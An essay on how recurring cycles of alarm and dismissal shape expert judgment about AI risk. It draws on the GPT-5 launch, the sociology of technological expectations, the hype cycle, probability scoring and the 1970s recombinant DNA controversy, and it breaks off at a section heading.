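# How cycles of alarm and dismissal shape expert judgment about AI risk

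## What is a cycle of alarm and dismissal?

A cycle of alarm and dismissal is a recurring pattern in public argument about new technologies. Someone with standing warns that a technology may soon cause grave harm (the alarm). Time passes without the harm, and critics reject the warning as exaggerated, mistaken or self-serving (the dismissal). Then a new warning restarts the argument. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), an alarm and a dismissal appeared within two days in September 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called such talk "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is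 not going to kill all humans*.

Marcus accepts that Coxon's former colleagues hold this belief but doubts that they are right, and most readers cannot settle that for themselves. VandeHei and Allen thought it reckless to ignore the insiders but conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". People who cannot assess a warning tend to judge the speaker instead, and their opinion may depend on how earlier warnings turned out. The experts also lived through the earlier rounds of alarm and dismissal, and may have learned from them or only learned to hedge. Coxon claims that senior people in the industry soften their phrasing for the press and voice their fear in private.

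### The five steps

The cycle, stated as a hypothesis, runs as follows.

1. Someone makes a dramatic claim about what a technology will soon do, for good or ill.
2. The claim draws attention and money.
3. A date passes without the event, or a product disappoints.
4. A backlash follows, and critics turn on the claim and on the people they associate with it.
5. The next claim starts from a changed position, because audiences trust less, experts have moved their dates, or officials have lost interest.

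Nobody has shown that technologies reliably go through these steps. Later sections examine each link between the steps separately, because any one of them can fail on its own. For example, a startling claim may attract no money, or a predicted date may pass without anyone checking the prediction.

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 fits the steps unusually well. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, describes the sequence. Before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the model felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every topic. Technology companies were meanwhile spending enormous sums on data centers without knowing whether demand would follow. The model came out in August 2025 and posted record benchmark scores, but many users thought it was a step backward. Technical bugs also soured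 the reception, as did the abrupt withdrawal of older models, which OpenAI soon reversed. Within days David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) covered his post as good news about competition between AI companies.

The last step is harder to pin down. Most of the people interviewed for *Obsolete* said that their timelines, meaning their forecasts of when dangerous AI would arrive, had lengthened slightly over the year. Some worried more about Washington. *The biggest fallout from GPT-5's botched launch*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, warned that officials whose concern rises and falls with each product release will relax after every weak one, and that more weak ones will come. That prediction is based on one case. Alarm soon returned. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as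 at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading AI companies since 2023.

Scholars proposed such cycles long before the current debate about AI. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics, in which the public discovers a problem with alarm and enthusiasm, realizes what solving it would cost, and loses interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) checked the idea against records of government organization and found that organizational activity peaked during or just after the height of public concern. So a burst of attention can create institutions that remain after the public moves on.

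The four-stage cycle in Orben (2020), *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, is closer to the five-step hypothesis. Society becomes alarmed about a new technology, politicians ask scientists to study it, the scientists start from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology, and a newer technology arrives before they can give useful answers. Orben gives the example of radio. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and movie crime dramas. People stopped worrying about radio without a test refuting her or a predicted date passing, and later worried about television and smartphones in much the same terms. In Orben's account researchers forget and each round begins where the last one began, whereas under the five-step hypothesis people remember the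 last round and hold it against the next person who raises an alarm. Both could be true of different groups, with scientists forgetting and officials remembering, or the reverse.

The best-known model of this kind, the consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle", is also a reason to be cautious about cycles. Gartner has published it since 1995 as a curve on which expectations of a technology climb to a peak, collapse and partly recover. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the curve in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the data and the firm's reports did not match well. They still thought peaks and disappointments were worth studying without assuming a fixed curve. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) also describes a loose pattern in which expectations rise, disappointment often follows, and hype sometimes leads to breakthroughs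 but often does not. A cycle is easy to see in hindsight, when one can pick the technologies that had a peak and a crash. This selection leaves out technologies whose promoters delivered what they promised or whose critics were right the first time.

### Capability claims and claims of harm

The reaction to GPT-5 also shows a confusion, found throughout the debate, between claims about capability and claims about harm. Altman had promised a brilliant product, but the people Sacks declared wrong had warned of a catastrophe. A capability claim states what a technology can do or soon will do, while a claim of harm states what damage will follow. Coxon made both in one thread, writing that AI developers will soon have "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and that they are "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Since he holds both, he can serve as the first of four examples.

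Marcus accepts much of the capability claim but rejects the harm. He thinks that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, does not exist yet but presumably will one day. He denies that a motive and a superior mind would be enough to kill every human being. Someone would have to explain how, and he writes that he has never seen anyone alarmed about AI do so with any sophistication.

By contrast, researchers who use the label "AI ethics" tend to think that people overstate the speed of AI progress, according to Obsolete. They have often dismissed artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do whatever humans can) as science fiction or a scam. They still want regulation because of the harms AI is already causing.

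After GPT-5 was released, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

Whether the disappointment with GPT-5 supports Krishnan depends on which warning he had in mind. Slow progress counts against people who warned that AI would reach a dangerous level by a particular year. But Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of a book on the control of AI, says the case for concern "isn't about imminence". He warns that if people build machines more capable than themselves without knowing how to control them, they will be in grave danger. A poor product launch in 2025 has no bearing on that warning.

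Sacks made a better argument than Krishnan, and the Marginal Revolution post *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted it with approval. He argued that the warnings assumed a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself and leaves all others far behind. Instead, he said, the leading models had bunched together and companies kept overtaking one another, although he granted that progress was strong. This is a fair objection to any warning that needed a single runaway leader, but it is weaker against people like Coxon, who see the race between companies as itself the danger. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In the same exchange, which NDTV quoted, he called the risk from present models low, so the harmlessness of current products does not rebut his warning. He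 worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

So a failed promise can discredit a warning that never depended on it. The public understandably confuses the two, since the same people often issue both. Altman boasted about GPT-5 in 2025, and VandeHei and Allen list him among the OpenAI leaders who said in September 2026 that AI was entering a scary and uncontrollable phase. Warnings like Russell's have a drawback too, because although no missed date can discredit them, nothing short of the catastrophe can prove them right.

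### Who the experts are

Most expert judgment on AI risk comes from AI researchers, safety researchers, forecasters and company leaders. The largest body of evidence on AI researchers' views is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 people who had published in the field. Each participant received one of three versions of a question about human extinction, one of which was limited to the next 100 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of this kind suffer from framing effects, selection bias and anchoring, in which answers shift toward the first number a respondent sees.

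Safety researchers, such as Hubinger and Paul Christiano, study how AI systems might escape human control and how to prevent it. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Forecasters specialize in estimating the probability of events, whatever the subject. The best, called superforecasters, have a proven record, mostly on world politics and economics. Some projects combine the groups. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* draws on a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers who answer new questions every month, which makes it possible to see how the same people's views change. Company leaders decide what to build and when to release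 it. They see unreleased models before anyone else and have the most money at stake.

Some researchers are also company leaders. Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, were among more than 1,100 staff of leading AI companies who signed a July 2026 letter about slowing development.

Expertise in one of these groups does not automatically extend to the others' questions. Marcus applies this point to the AI companies, arguing that Coxon can testify to what his colleagues think, but that there is less reason to think technical staff know much about how the world works or how wars go. An extinction forecast requires that knowledge as well as knowledge of computers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.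 Respondents fell into two camps, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Prominent researchers' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). At least one of these two estimates is badly wrong, and it is impossible to tell which from the researchers' titles or prizes.

### Probability forecasts and how to score them

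Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a probability forecast. If AI kills nobody in the next ten years, that won't prove him wrong, because he gave the good outcome a chance of up to 90%. Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable requires many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance occur, and about half of those given 50%.

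*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) reports on 85 rain forecasts that included a probability. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. They could tell wetter days from drier ones, but they were much too confident.

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by hedging or playing the system. The usual modern form of his score, for a single yes-or-no event, is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

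(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the gap between p and o is 0.9, and the score is the square of that, 0.81. A forecaster who said 50% has a gap of 0.5 and scores 0.25.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
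| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

(Brier himself added the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every number and gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability of an event is q but states p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her choice of p affects only the first term, which is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. She therefore worsens her expected score if she exaggerates for effect or tones a number down to sound sensible.

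A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. In a run of ten occasions in Brier's paper, it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't have helped anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella. She would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 because they separated the wet occasions from the dry.

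It can take many forecasts of rare disasters to tell which forecaster is better. If several unrelated dangers each have a true chance of 10%, an alarmed forecaster who says 10% for each is right, and a dismissive one who says zero is wrong. Yet each time a danger fails to appear, the alarmed forecaster scores slightly worse, with a squared error of 0.01 against 0. After ten dangers, there is still a 35% chance that none has struck and the dismissive forecaster leads. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. By contrast, claims that AI will gain a capability by a given date come due every few months, and anyone can check them. Most of the track record by which people can judge AI experts is therefore about capabilities, and an expert who correctly predicted when a machine would pass an exam may still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

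## How do expectations bring in money and attention?

The second step of the cycle, in which a dramatic claim draws attention and money, is the subject of the sociology of expectations. This branch of science and technology studies examines how statements about the future shape what people do in the present. Scholars in the field set up a research group in 2002 and, according to Expectations Network's *About the network*, regard expectations as "fundamentally decisive" for the fortunes of technologies. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) urge their colleagues to study what people achieve by making a prediction and to leave aside whether it will come true.

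The sociologist Robert Merton described the simplest case of a self-fulfilling expectation in 1948. If enough depositors hear that their bank is about to collapse, they withdraw their money, and the bank collapses. A promise about a technology works more slowly and less surely. When someone says that the technology will cure a disease or replace a fuel, investors, ministries and students commit money and years of work to it. Their effort may make the promise come true, but they have spent the money even if it doesn't.

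Promises matter most when there is little else to go on. Firms and governments can back only a few emerging technologies at a time. In *Competing expectations*, a thesis on the hydrogen car, Bakker (2011) points out that they have to compare claims about what each technology might become, because a young technology's price and performance don't yet show the best it can do.

### From promise to requirement

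*The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998), by Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, traces how a promise became funded research. A membrane is a thin sheet that lets some substances pass and blocks others, so it can remove salt from seawater or waste from a kidney patient's blood. Various groups worked on membranes for their own purposes. Then people began to speak of "membrane technology" as a single field with a shared future, before much of a field existed.

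The sequence starts when someone promises that membranes will one day separate all kinds of mixtures better than existing methods. At this stage, nobody has to invest anything or act on the promise.

Once a promise about a technology circulates, other people have to take a position on it. A chemical company that has never thought about membranes must decide whether to invest, since a competitor might. A ministry must decide whether the country needs a program. Even skeptics have to explain why they think the promise is inflated, which keeps the subject under discussion.

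Next, the promise becomes a research agenda. To replace other methods, membranes must last, resist clogging, and be cheap enough to use on a large scale. Each shortcoming becomes a problem that somebody can take on, and people who had little to do with one another start working through the same list.

The agenda then becomes a requirement. Managers and funders expect researchers to do what they said could be done, and measure their progress against milestones. In his 1993 doctoral thesis, van Lente described this as a cycle. After each round of results, people strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise, and they may forgive a shortfall if earlier results were good.

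Researchers who are required to deliver on a promise also receive money and protection. For a time, their funders agree not to ask whether the work is profitable. Van Lente found the same protection on a smaller scale in a research project at the chemical company Akzo, where expectations set the research agenda and kept the project going. A whole community of specialists formed around membrane technology while it was still mostly a possibility.

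The French scholar Pierre-Benoît Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* (2010), lists other labels that people coined or took up to attract resources: "biotechnology" in the 1970s, "nanotechnology" at the end of the 1990s and "synthetic biology" in the 2000s. Joly argues that a promise needs a problem to solve, and is more attractive if the problem is urgent and widely recognized. It must also be credible, which depends on the promisers' record and connections, and above all on support from specialists. A common way to gain credibility in public is to present progress as a law of nature. Joly's example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Calling this human-made pattern a law suggests that the future it describes is inevitable.

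As the sequence advances, several options narrow to one promise, which becomes a requirement and then something that looks like a necessity. Joly argues that an option nobody supports early on dies out, so people can rarely check afterward whether another path would have been better. Joly and Le Renard (2021) also argue that promises align many people's expectations, which lets them build the new path together.

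This account also applies to the later steps of the cycle. When backers turn a promise into milestones, they set dates on which they can fail, and critics need only wait for those dates. Joly also suggests that broader claims for an innovation provoke stronger opposing stories. He does not measure this and offers it as a conjecture, but it would explain why grand promises so often meet grand warnings, while modest ones may not.

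### What people do with old promises

To find out whether experts learn to discount promises that regularly disappoint, Brown and Michael interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. Their interviewees included researchers in companies and public institutes, surgeons, regulators and a patients' representative. They also ran focus groups with members of the public.

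In the early 1990s the field seemed close to success. New genetic techniques allowed scientists to mark pig tissue with features of the human immune system, in the hope that a patient's body would not reject it. One leading British company expected clinical trials in 1996. A decade later the respondents remembered that time with some embarrassment. One researcher recalled heart surgeons talking as if everyone would get a pig's heart at fifty. A kidney surgeon blamed a prominent scientist for encouraging talk of "clinical trials next week" and a drug company for believing it. A government regulator pointed out that the oversight committee still had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because its founders had expected whole-organ transplants.

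All of them told much the same story, of early hope followed by obstacles. Brown and Michael then asked whether it applied to stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue and were attracting great excitement at the time. The kidney surgeon thought stem cells would meet smaller obstacles, because putting a pig's kidney into a human being went against basic biology and using stem cells did not. But a biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, where scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep, expected stem cells to run into the "same brick walls". He thought both booms happened because researchers need money and hype brings it in.

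Brown and Michael attribute the difference to people's distance from the laboratory. Those who did the primary research had seen experiments fail and were wary of both technologies. People further away, including possible users of the results, could admit that the last promise had failed and still believe the next. The pattern resembles what the sociologist Donald MacKenzie calls the certainty trough, in which confidence is highest among those who use knowledge without producing it. The same scientist can also be cautious in the laboratory and confident in front of investors. Brown and Michael see no necessary contradiction in this, since the scientist plays a different role in each place. They do see a problem of accountability, because founders can profit from a rising share price long before anyone finds out whether the technology works, while investors, patients and governments bear the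 losses.

The interviews are better evidence for how people use memory than for the effect of distance. Brown and Michael call their fieldwork a "small" snapshot, and they themselves decided who counted as close. The surgeon had worked on the immunology of xenotransplantation, so he was close to one technology and far from the other. Respondents also stood to gain from what they said, because doubts about stem cells could slow a competitor and optimism could help a new field find support. They were also recalling their earlier views after they knew the outcome, and people tend to remember their old expectations as closer to what happened than they were.

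The respondents' disappointment did not settle whether xenotransplantation had a future either. The Roslin researcher thought it might return with new people and more robust techniques, though he would not bet on it. In March 2024, surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient.

Still, recalling a failed promise did not make people generally skeptical. The surgeon knew exactly how he and his colleagues had been misled, but he found a reason to think it would not happen again. His reason may have been good, but admitting to having believed earlier hype does not show that an expert is any harder to mislead now.

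### Fears that work like promises

Alarming statements about the future can set off the same sequence as hopeful ones, because they also raise an urgent problem and force others to take a position. Joly's example is climate change, where people who are jointly convinced that a future is unacceptable change what they do now. Warnings that mobilize resources in this way may still be true.

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how fear contributed to the excitement over chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He read companies' web pages presenting six popular chatbots, posts and statements by well-known technology figures, and articles in *The New York Times* up to August 2024. He found four recurring elements. Companies presented systems that predict text as if they were sources of knowledge. The chatbots' uncanny behavior unsettled journalists and users. The press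 covered product releases as a battle between giants. Prominent figures described the technology as leading either to an apocalypse or to something like salvation. In February 2023, for example, Sam Altman called the passage to superintelligence perhaps the most important "and hopeful, and scary" project in human history.

In Bareis' account, fear and hope work the same way. Both convey that something enormous is coming and that there is little time to act, so people fear either being harmed or being left out. Both need an audience, and he treats the journalists and users who pass the claims on as collaborators. He borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the actual troubles of the present. Worrying that a product may become all-powerful implies that it is impressive, so critics who repeat the worry can end up promoting the product, a habit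 known as criti-hype.

Bareis defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, and he classes talk of apocalypse as hype without testing whether the danger is real, which limits what his study can show. The study establishes that promises and fears appeared side by side, often from the same people, and that the press carried both. But it does not measure how much money followed, or whether the frightening statements brought in more than the cheerful ones.

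*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, by Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, goes further and traces the money to uncertainty itself. Ordinary hype is short-lived because it depends on the impression that an opportunity is about to close. Belsunces uses "deep hype" for promises that reach into an undefined future and concern the whole of civilization. Nobody can check these promises in the present, so they can hold attention and investment for much longer. He divides the uncertainties about AGI into those about the technology itself (what the term means, what AGI would be used for, when it would arrive and what it would be worth) and those about its consequences, from the economy and international rivalry to human survival. In his view, each gap in knowledge leaves room for stories, which are easier to produce than facts.

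Promises of this kind suit venture capital, which funds young companies that may have no profits in the hope that a few will grow enormously. Its investors bet on products that do not exist yet, and a vague promise can attract several investors who each imagine a different one. Belsunces adds that the risk of extinction helps them justify the bet. If someone has to build AGI safely to protect humanity, then backing a company that is trying to do so is a duty as well as a gamble.

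Belsunces's argument is theoretical and rests on selected statements and documents from leading figures in AGI. He notes that OpenAI raised the largest single funding round ever by a private technology start-up, but a company can raise money because it has customers, and we cannot tell from the size of the round which statements persuaded the investors. He also overstates how hard the promises are to check, since the same companies make claims about their next models that can be checked within months.

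Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that researchers competing for funds have an incentive to exaggerate the speed and novelty of their work and to play down problems of safety and reliability. On Belsunces' account, by contrast, people who want money advertise danger. Both accounts can be right if they concern different dangers. A company gains nothing from publicizing that its product makes things up, but it may lose little, and perhaps gain something, by saying that a later product could be powerful enough to threaten everyone. Neither paper tests this explanation.

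### Does hype follow a curve?

The sociologists describe promises that people revise again and again, with no fixed ending. Gartner's hype cycle is much more definite, with a name for each stage. Technologies fall from the "peak of inflated expectations" into a "trough of disillusionment". Those that survive it climb a "slope of enlightenment", as users work out what they are good for, and reach a "plateau of productivity".

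The hype cycle began when Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, noticed that interest and press coverage would rise around a new technology and then fall, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*. Often the technology disappeared from view, then began to reappear a year or two later. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, explained that the cycle appeals to businesses because older models, which chart how a technology's performance improves and how customers adopt it, offer little help with its earliest years, when a company must decide whether to get involved. Gartner still offers the cycle as a guide to timing, telling clients that those willing to take risks can move early, while more moderate ones can wait for a sound case on costs and benefits.

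The curve is useful for timing only if it describes most technologies, and in particular if recovery is likely. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, combined Gartner's reports from successive years to see how technologies moved through them. They also found that the theory combines two different ideas. One is a burst of expectation, which concerns what people believe. The other is the S-curve, on which a technology's performance improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The first half of Gartner's curve mostly follows belief and the second half mostly follows performance, so no single quantity rises, falls and rises again. Steinert later returned to Gartner's databases with Dedehayir in the review described earlier, which found a poor match between the data and the reports. Bareis cites Rip's harsher judgment that the hype cycle is a "folk theory".

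*The Economist* estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment to wide use. Many others come into wide use without going through this cycle. Of those that fall into the trough of disappointment, it estimated that about six in ten never recover. An investor who buys after a crash because the curve shows a recovery would therefore be wrong more often than right.

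Fields also differ in how they recover from disappointment. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) compares internet telephone calls, gene therapy, and superconductors that work at relatively high temperatures, and finds that their hype cycles varied greatly in shape. Recovery depended on how expectations for single projects, expectations for the technical field, and society's broad hopes supported one another. If a project fails but people still believe in the field, the money can move to the next project.

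*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* also concludes from that comparison that a technology with broad or vague uses can survive disappointment, because its promoters can rename it or point it at another market. Promoters of a technology with a single defined use don't have those options. But disappointment with one technology can also damage confidence in the wider field. Joly notes that when gene therapy failed to deliver, critics and public authorities began to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole.

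AI is a broad technology, so by this reasoning a weak product should do it limited harm, because belief in the field can sustain it until the next release. The quick return of both promises and alarms after GPT-5 is at least consistent with this.

The hype cycle can influence events even though it describes them poorly. Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025) justify their review of it by citing its prominent influence on investors' decisions. If investors expect a trough, some will sell at the first sign of trouble, and their selling will help to produce one. Sociologists of expectations study how statements about the future, such as this curve, shape present action.

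### Did the promises cause the funding?

Much of this literature consists of case studies, and the main objection is that they don't show that promises cause funding. A scholar picks a field that exists today, such as membranes, and finds that bold promises in its early years were followed by money. But people have made bold promises about nearly every new technology, including those that nobody funded and nobody now studies. Showing that promises bring in money would require knowing how often people made them and no funding followed.

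Even where money followed a promise, the promise may not have been the reason. Funders may have backed membranes because the early results were good, which they could see for themselves. Or the money may have come first. According to Thais, private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, and plentiful funds and the demand for quick returns reward exaggeration. She cites the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on a well-known image-recognition test and could then advertise a better result. When funding produces promises in this way, a historian who finds the two together could easily mistake the promises for the cause.

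The sociologists reply partly by studying failures. Xenotransplantation attracted a drug company's money in the 1990s although it could not deliver what its supporters expected, so its backers must have been responding to an expectation rather than to a technology that worked. Research on rival technologies gives a second answer. The hydrogen car that Bakker studied competed with other technologies for the same limited support, and only some of them received it. Price and performance could not decide between them, so something else did, and claims about their future are an obvious candidate.

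A third answer is that promise and funding may not be separate enough for one to cause the other. In van Lente and Rip's sequence, a ministry that makes membranes a priority adopts the promise, and its program is a further statement that membranes have a future. Joly likewise treats promises as involving experiments and investment as well as words. This is a fair description of how such decisions happen, but it also makes the claim that promises bring in funding harder to test, because if funding is part of the promise, we could never find one without the other.

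The replies answer part of the objection. The failures show that money does not go only to what works, but it may still go to whatever is fashionable, or to the people with the best connections, who would have been funded whatever they promised. The failures in the literature are also technologies that disappointed after they had raised money. Promises that never raised any leave few documents behind, and few scholars look for them. A better test would follow a large set of proposals from the day they were made, successful or not, and compare projects of similar merit whose proposers promised more or less.

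If promises attract investment and investment also encourages promises, many confident forecasts in a year of heavy investment are weaker evidence about the technology than the same forecasts would be from people who aren't trying to raise money.

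## What did alarm and promise do to biotechnology?

Two episodes in biotechnology are old enough to compare what experts said with what happened. In the 1970s, molecular biologists warned that their new technique, recombinant DNA, might create dangerous organisms, and within a few years many of them had withdrawn the warning. In the 1990s, doctors and companies promised that gene therapy would cure inherited diseases. Some patients in the trials died or developed cancer, funding fell, and approved treatments arrived a decade or more after many people had given up on them.

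### The scientists' own alarm

To make recombinant DNA, researchers typically cut open a small loop of bacterial DNA, insert a gene from another species, and put the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene whenever it divides. Almost all of the bacterium's DNA is still its own, and Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, puts the foreign share at less than one part in a thousand.

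In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial DNA to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. A student on the project hoped to grow the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned Berg to object, and later called the state of such research a "pre-Hiroshima condition". After consulting colleagues, Berg postponed the *E. coli* part of the work. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, during the dispute that followed.

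Some evidence about SV40 was already reassuring. Experts who met in January 1973 saw no sign that cancer rates had changed among the several million people who had received polio vaccine contaminated with the virus. They also found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people, but later research showed that several do.

The alarm grew in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer of the University of California told a meeting about an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the pieces will stick to any other DNA cut the same way. "Now we can combine any DNA," someone called out. The participants wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that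 can copy itself inside a cell. The letter also called for caution with other animal genes, an NIH committee to write safety rules, and an international meeting. Nobody had seen a recombinant organism harm anyone, so the signatories argued from what the technique made possible and from not knowing what it would do.

*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that scientists universally observed the pause, although it dismayed many of them. The field was fiercely competitive, and many biologists already feared that safer laboratories would use up research money. There was also commercial interest. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) traces both the call for caution and the hope of using bacteria to make drugs to the same work, in which John Morrow and others showed that bacteria could copy animal genes.

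In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how the work could resume. Two British specialists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass its DNA to other gut bacteria. Anderson asked the panel that had proposed strict rules how many of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. But not all disease specialists agreed with Anderson. Stanley Falkow, who had medical training and an encyclopedic knowledge of bacteria, was among the more cautious scientists.

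On the second day James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter asking for a worldwide pause, called for an end to it. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at NIH, asked him what had changed in six months. Fredrickson records no answer. Some evidence had reached the meeting, but it did not obviously explain why Watson had changed his mind.

The most useful idea to come out of the meeting was biological containment, which the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner championed. Researchers would work with bacteria and viruses too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists about lawsuits, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over their experiments. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The next morning they voted, with four or five against, that most work should go ahead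 under safeguards.

### From strict rules to loose ones

The day after the meeting, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. The full guidelines followed in mid-1976. They prohibited some experiments and sorted the rest by hazard, with four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets that researchers reached into through gloves. There was still no evidence of harm and little new evidence of safety. The rules applied to institutions that took NIH money and did not cover private companies.

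By then the argument had spread beyond scientists. Harvard's plan for a high-containment laboratory provoked an exposé in a local newspaper and two public hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Current Opinion*, by the activist scientists' group Science for the People, reported that the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier experiments. The moratorium lasted about six months. The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) printed a debate from that October in which a Harvard biologist doubted that anyone could enforce the NIH rules. He said that every level of containment required insect control, and that his own building was "absolutely infested with little red Egyptian ants".

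The council appointed a review board that included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 that the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions, and the council agreed. The board had no new experimental evidence, but its members, who had no careers in the field, reached nearly the same position as the scientists.

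Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and heard more than 100 witnesses, but no bill reached the floor of either house. Some of the scientists who had raised the alarm now argued against legislation. That October Berg wrote that the evidence did not support his original fear that the research could spread novel organisms, and he called a House bill unnecessary. He had sounded less sure in a March television interview quoted by the history of science magazine Distillations. Asked whether he regretted speaking out, he said, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," but he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again.

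The workshop that did most to change expert opinion took place between these two statements, in June 1977, when specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become dangerous. They agreed that the strain was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Unlike many people at Asilomar, they had long experience with gut infections. The commercial prospects were changing at the same time. Boyer had co-founded Genentech in 1976, and in 1977 he and his collaborators got bacteria to make somatostatin, a human hormone. Human insulin followed in 1978.

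In December 1978, after public hearings and two rounds of comment, NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. It also enlarged its advisory committee, which at first had only scientists, from 14 members to 25, and reserved places for people who knew about law, public attitudes or the environment. From then on it revised the rules about every three months, nearly always to relax them.

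The most direct test of the original fear was published only after this first big relaxation. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH led experiments with polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily. They put the virus's DNA into K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. This was close to the situation that had worried Pollack, but with mice at risk instead of people. Some recombinant DNA did infect mice when the researchers packed it into a virus that attacks bacteria and injected it, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself. The results reassured most biologists, but Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in December 1979 that they were cause for concern because they showed a new route by which viral DNA could infect an animal. NIH's advisory committee had voted that September to exempt most K-12 experiments from the rules. NIH officials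 may have known the results before publication, since the experimenters were their colleagues, so the order of publication doesn't prove that they acted without the evidence.

### Evidence or interests?

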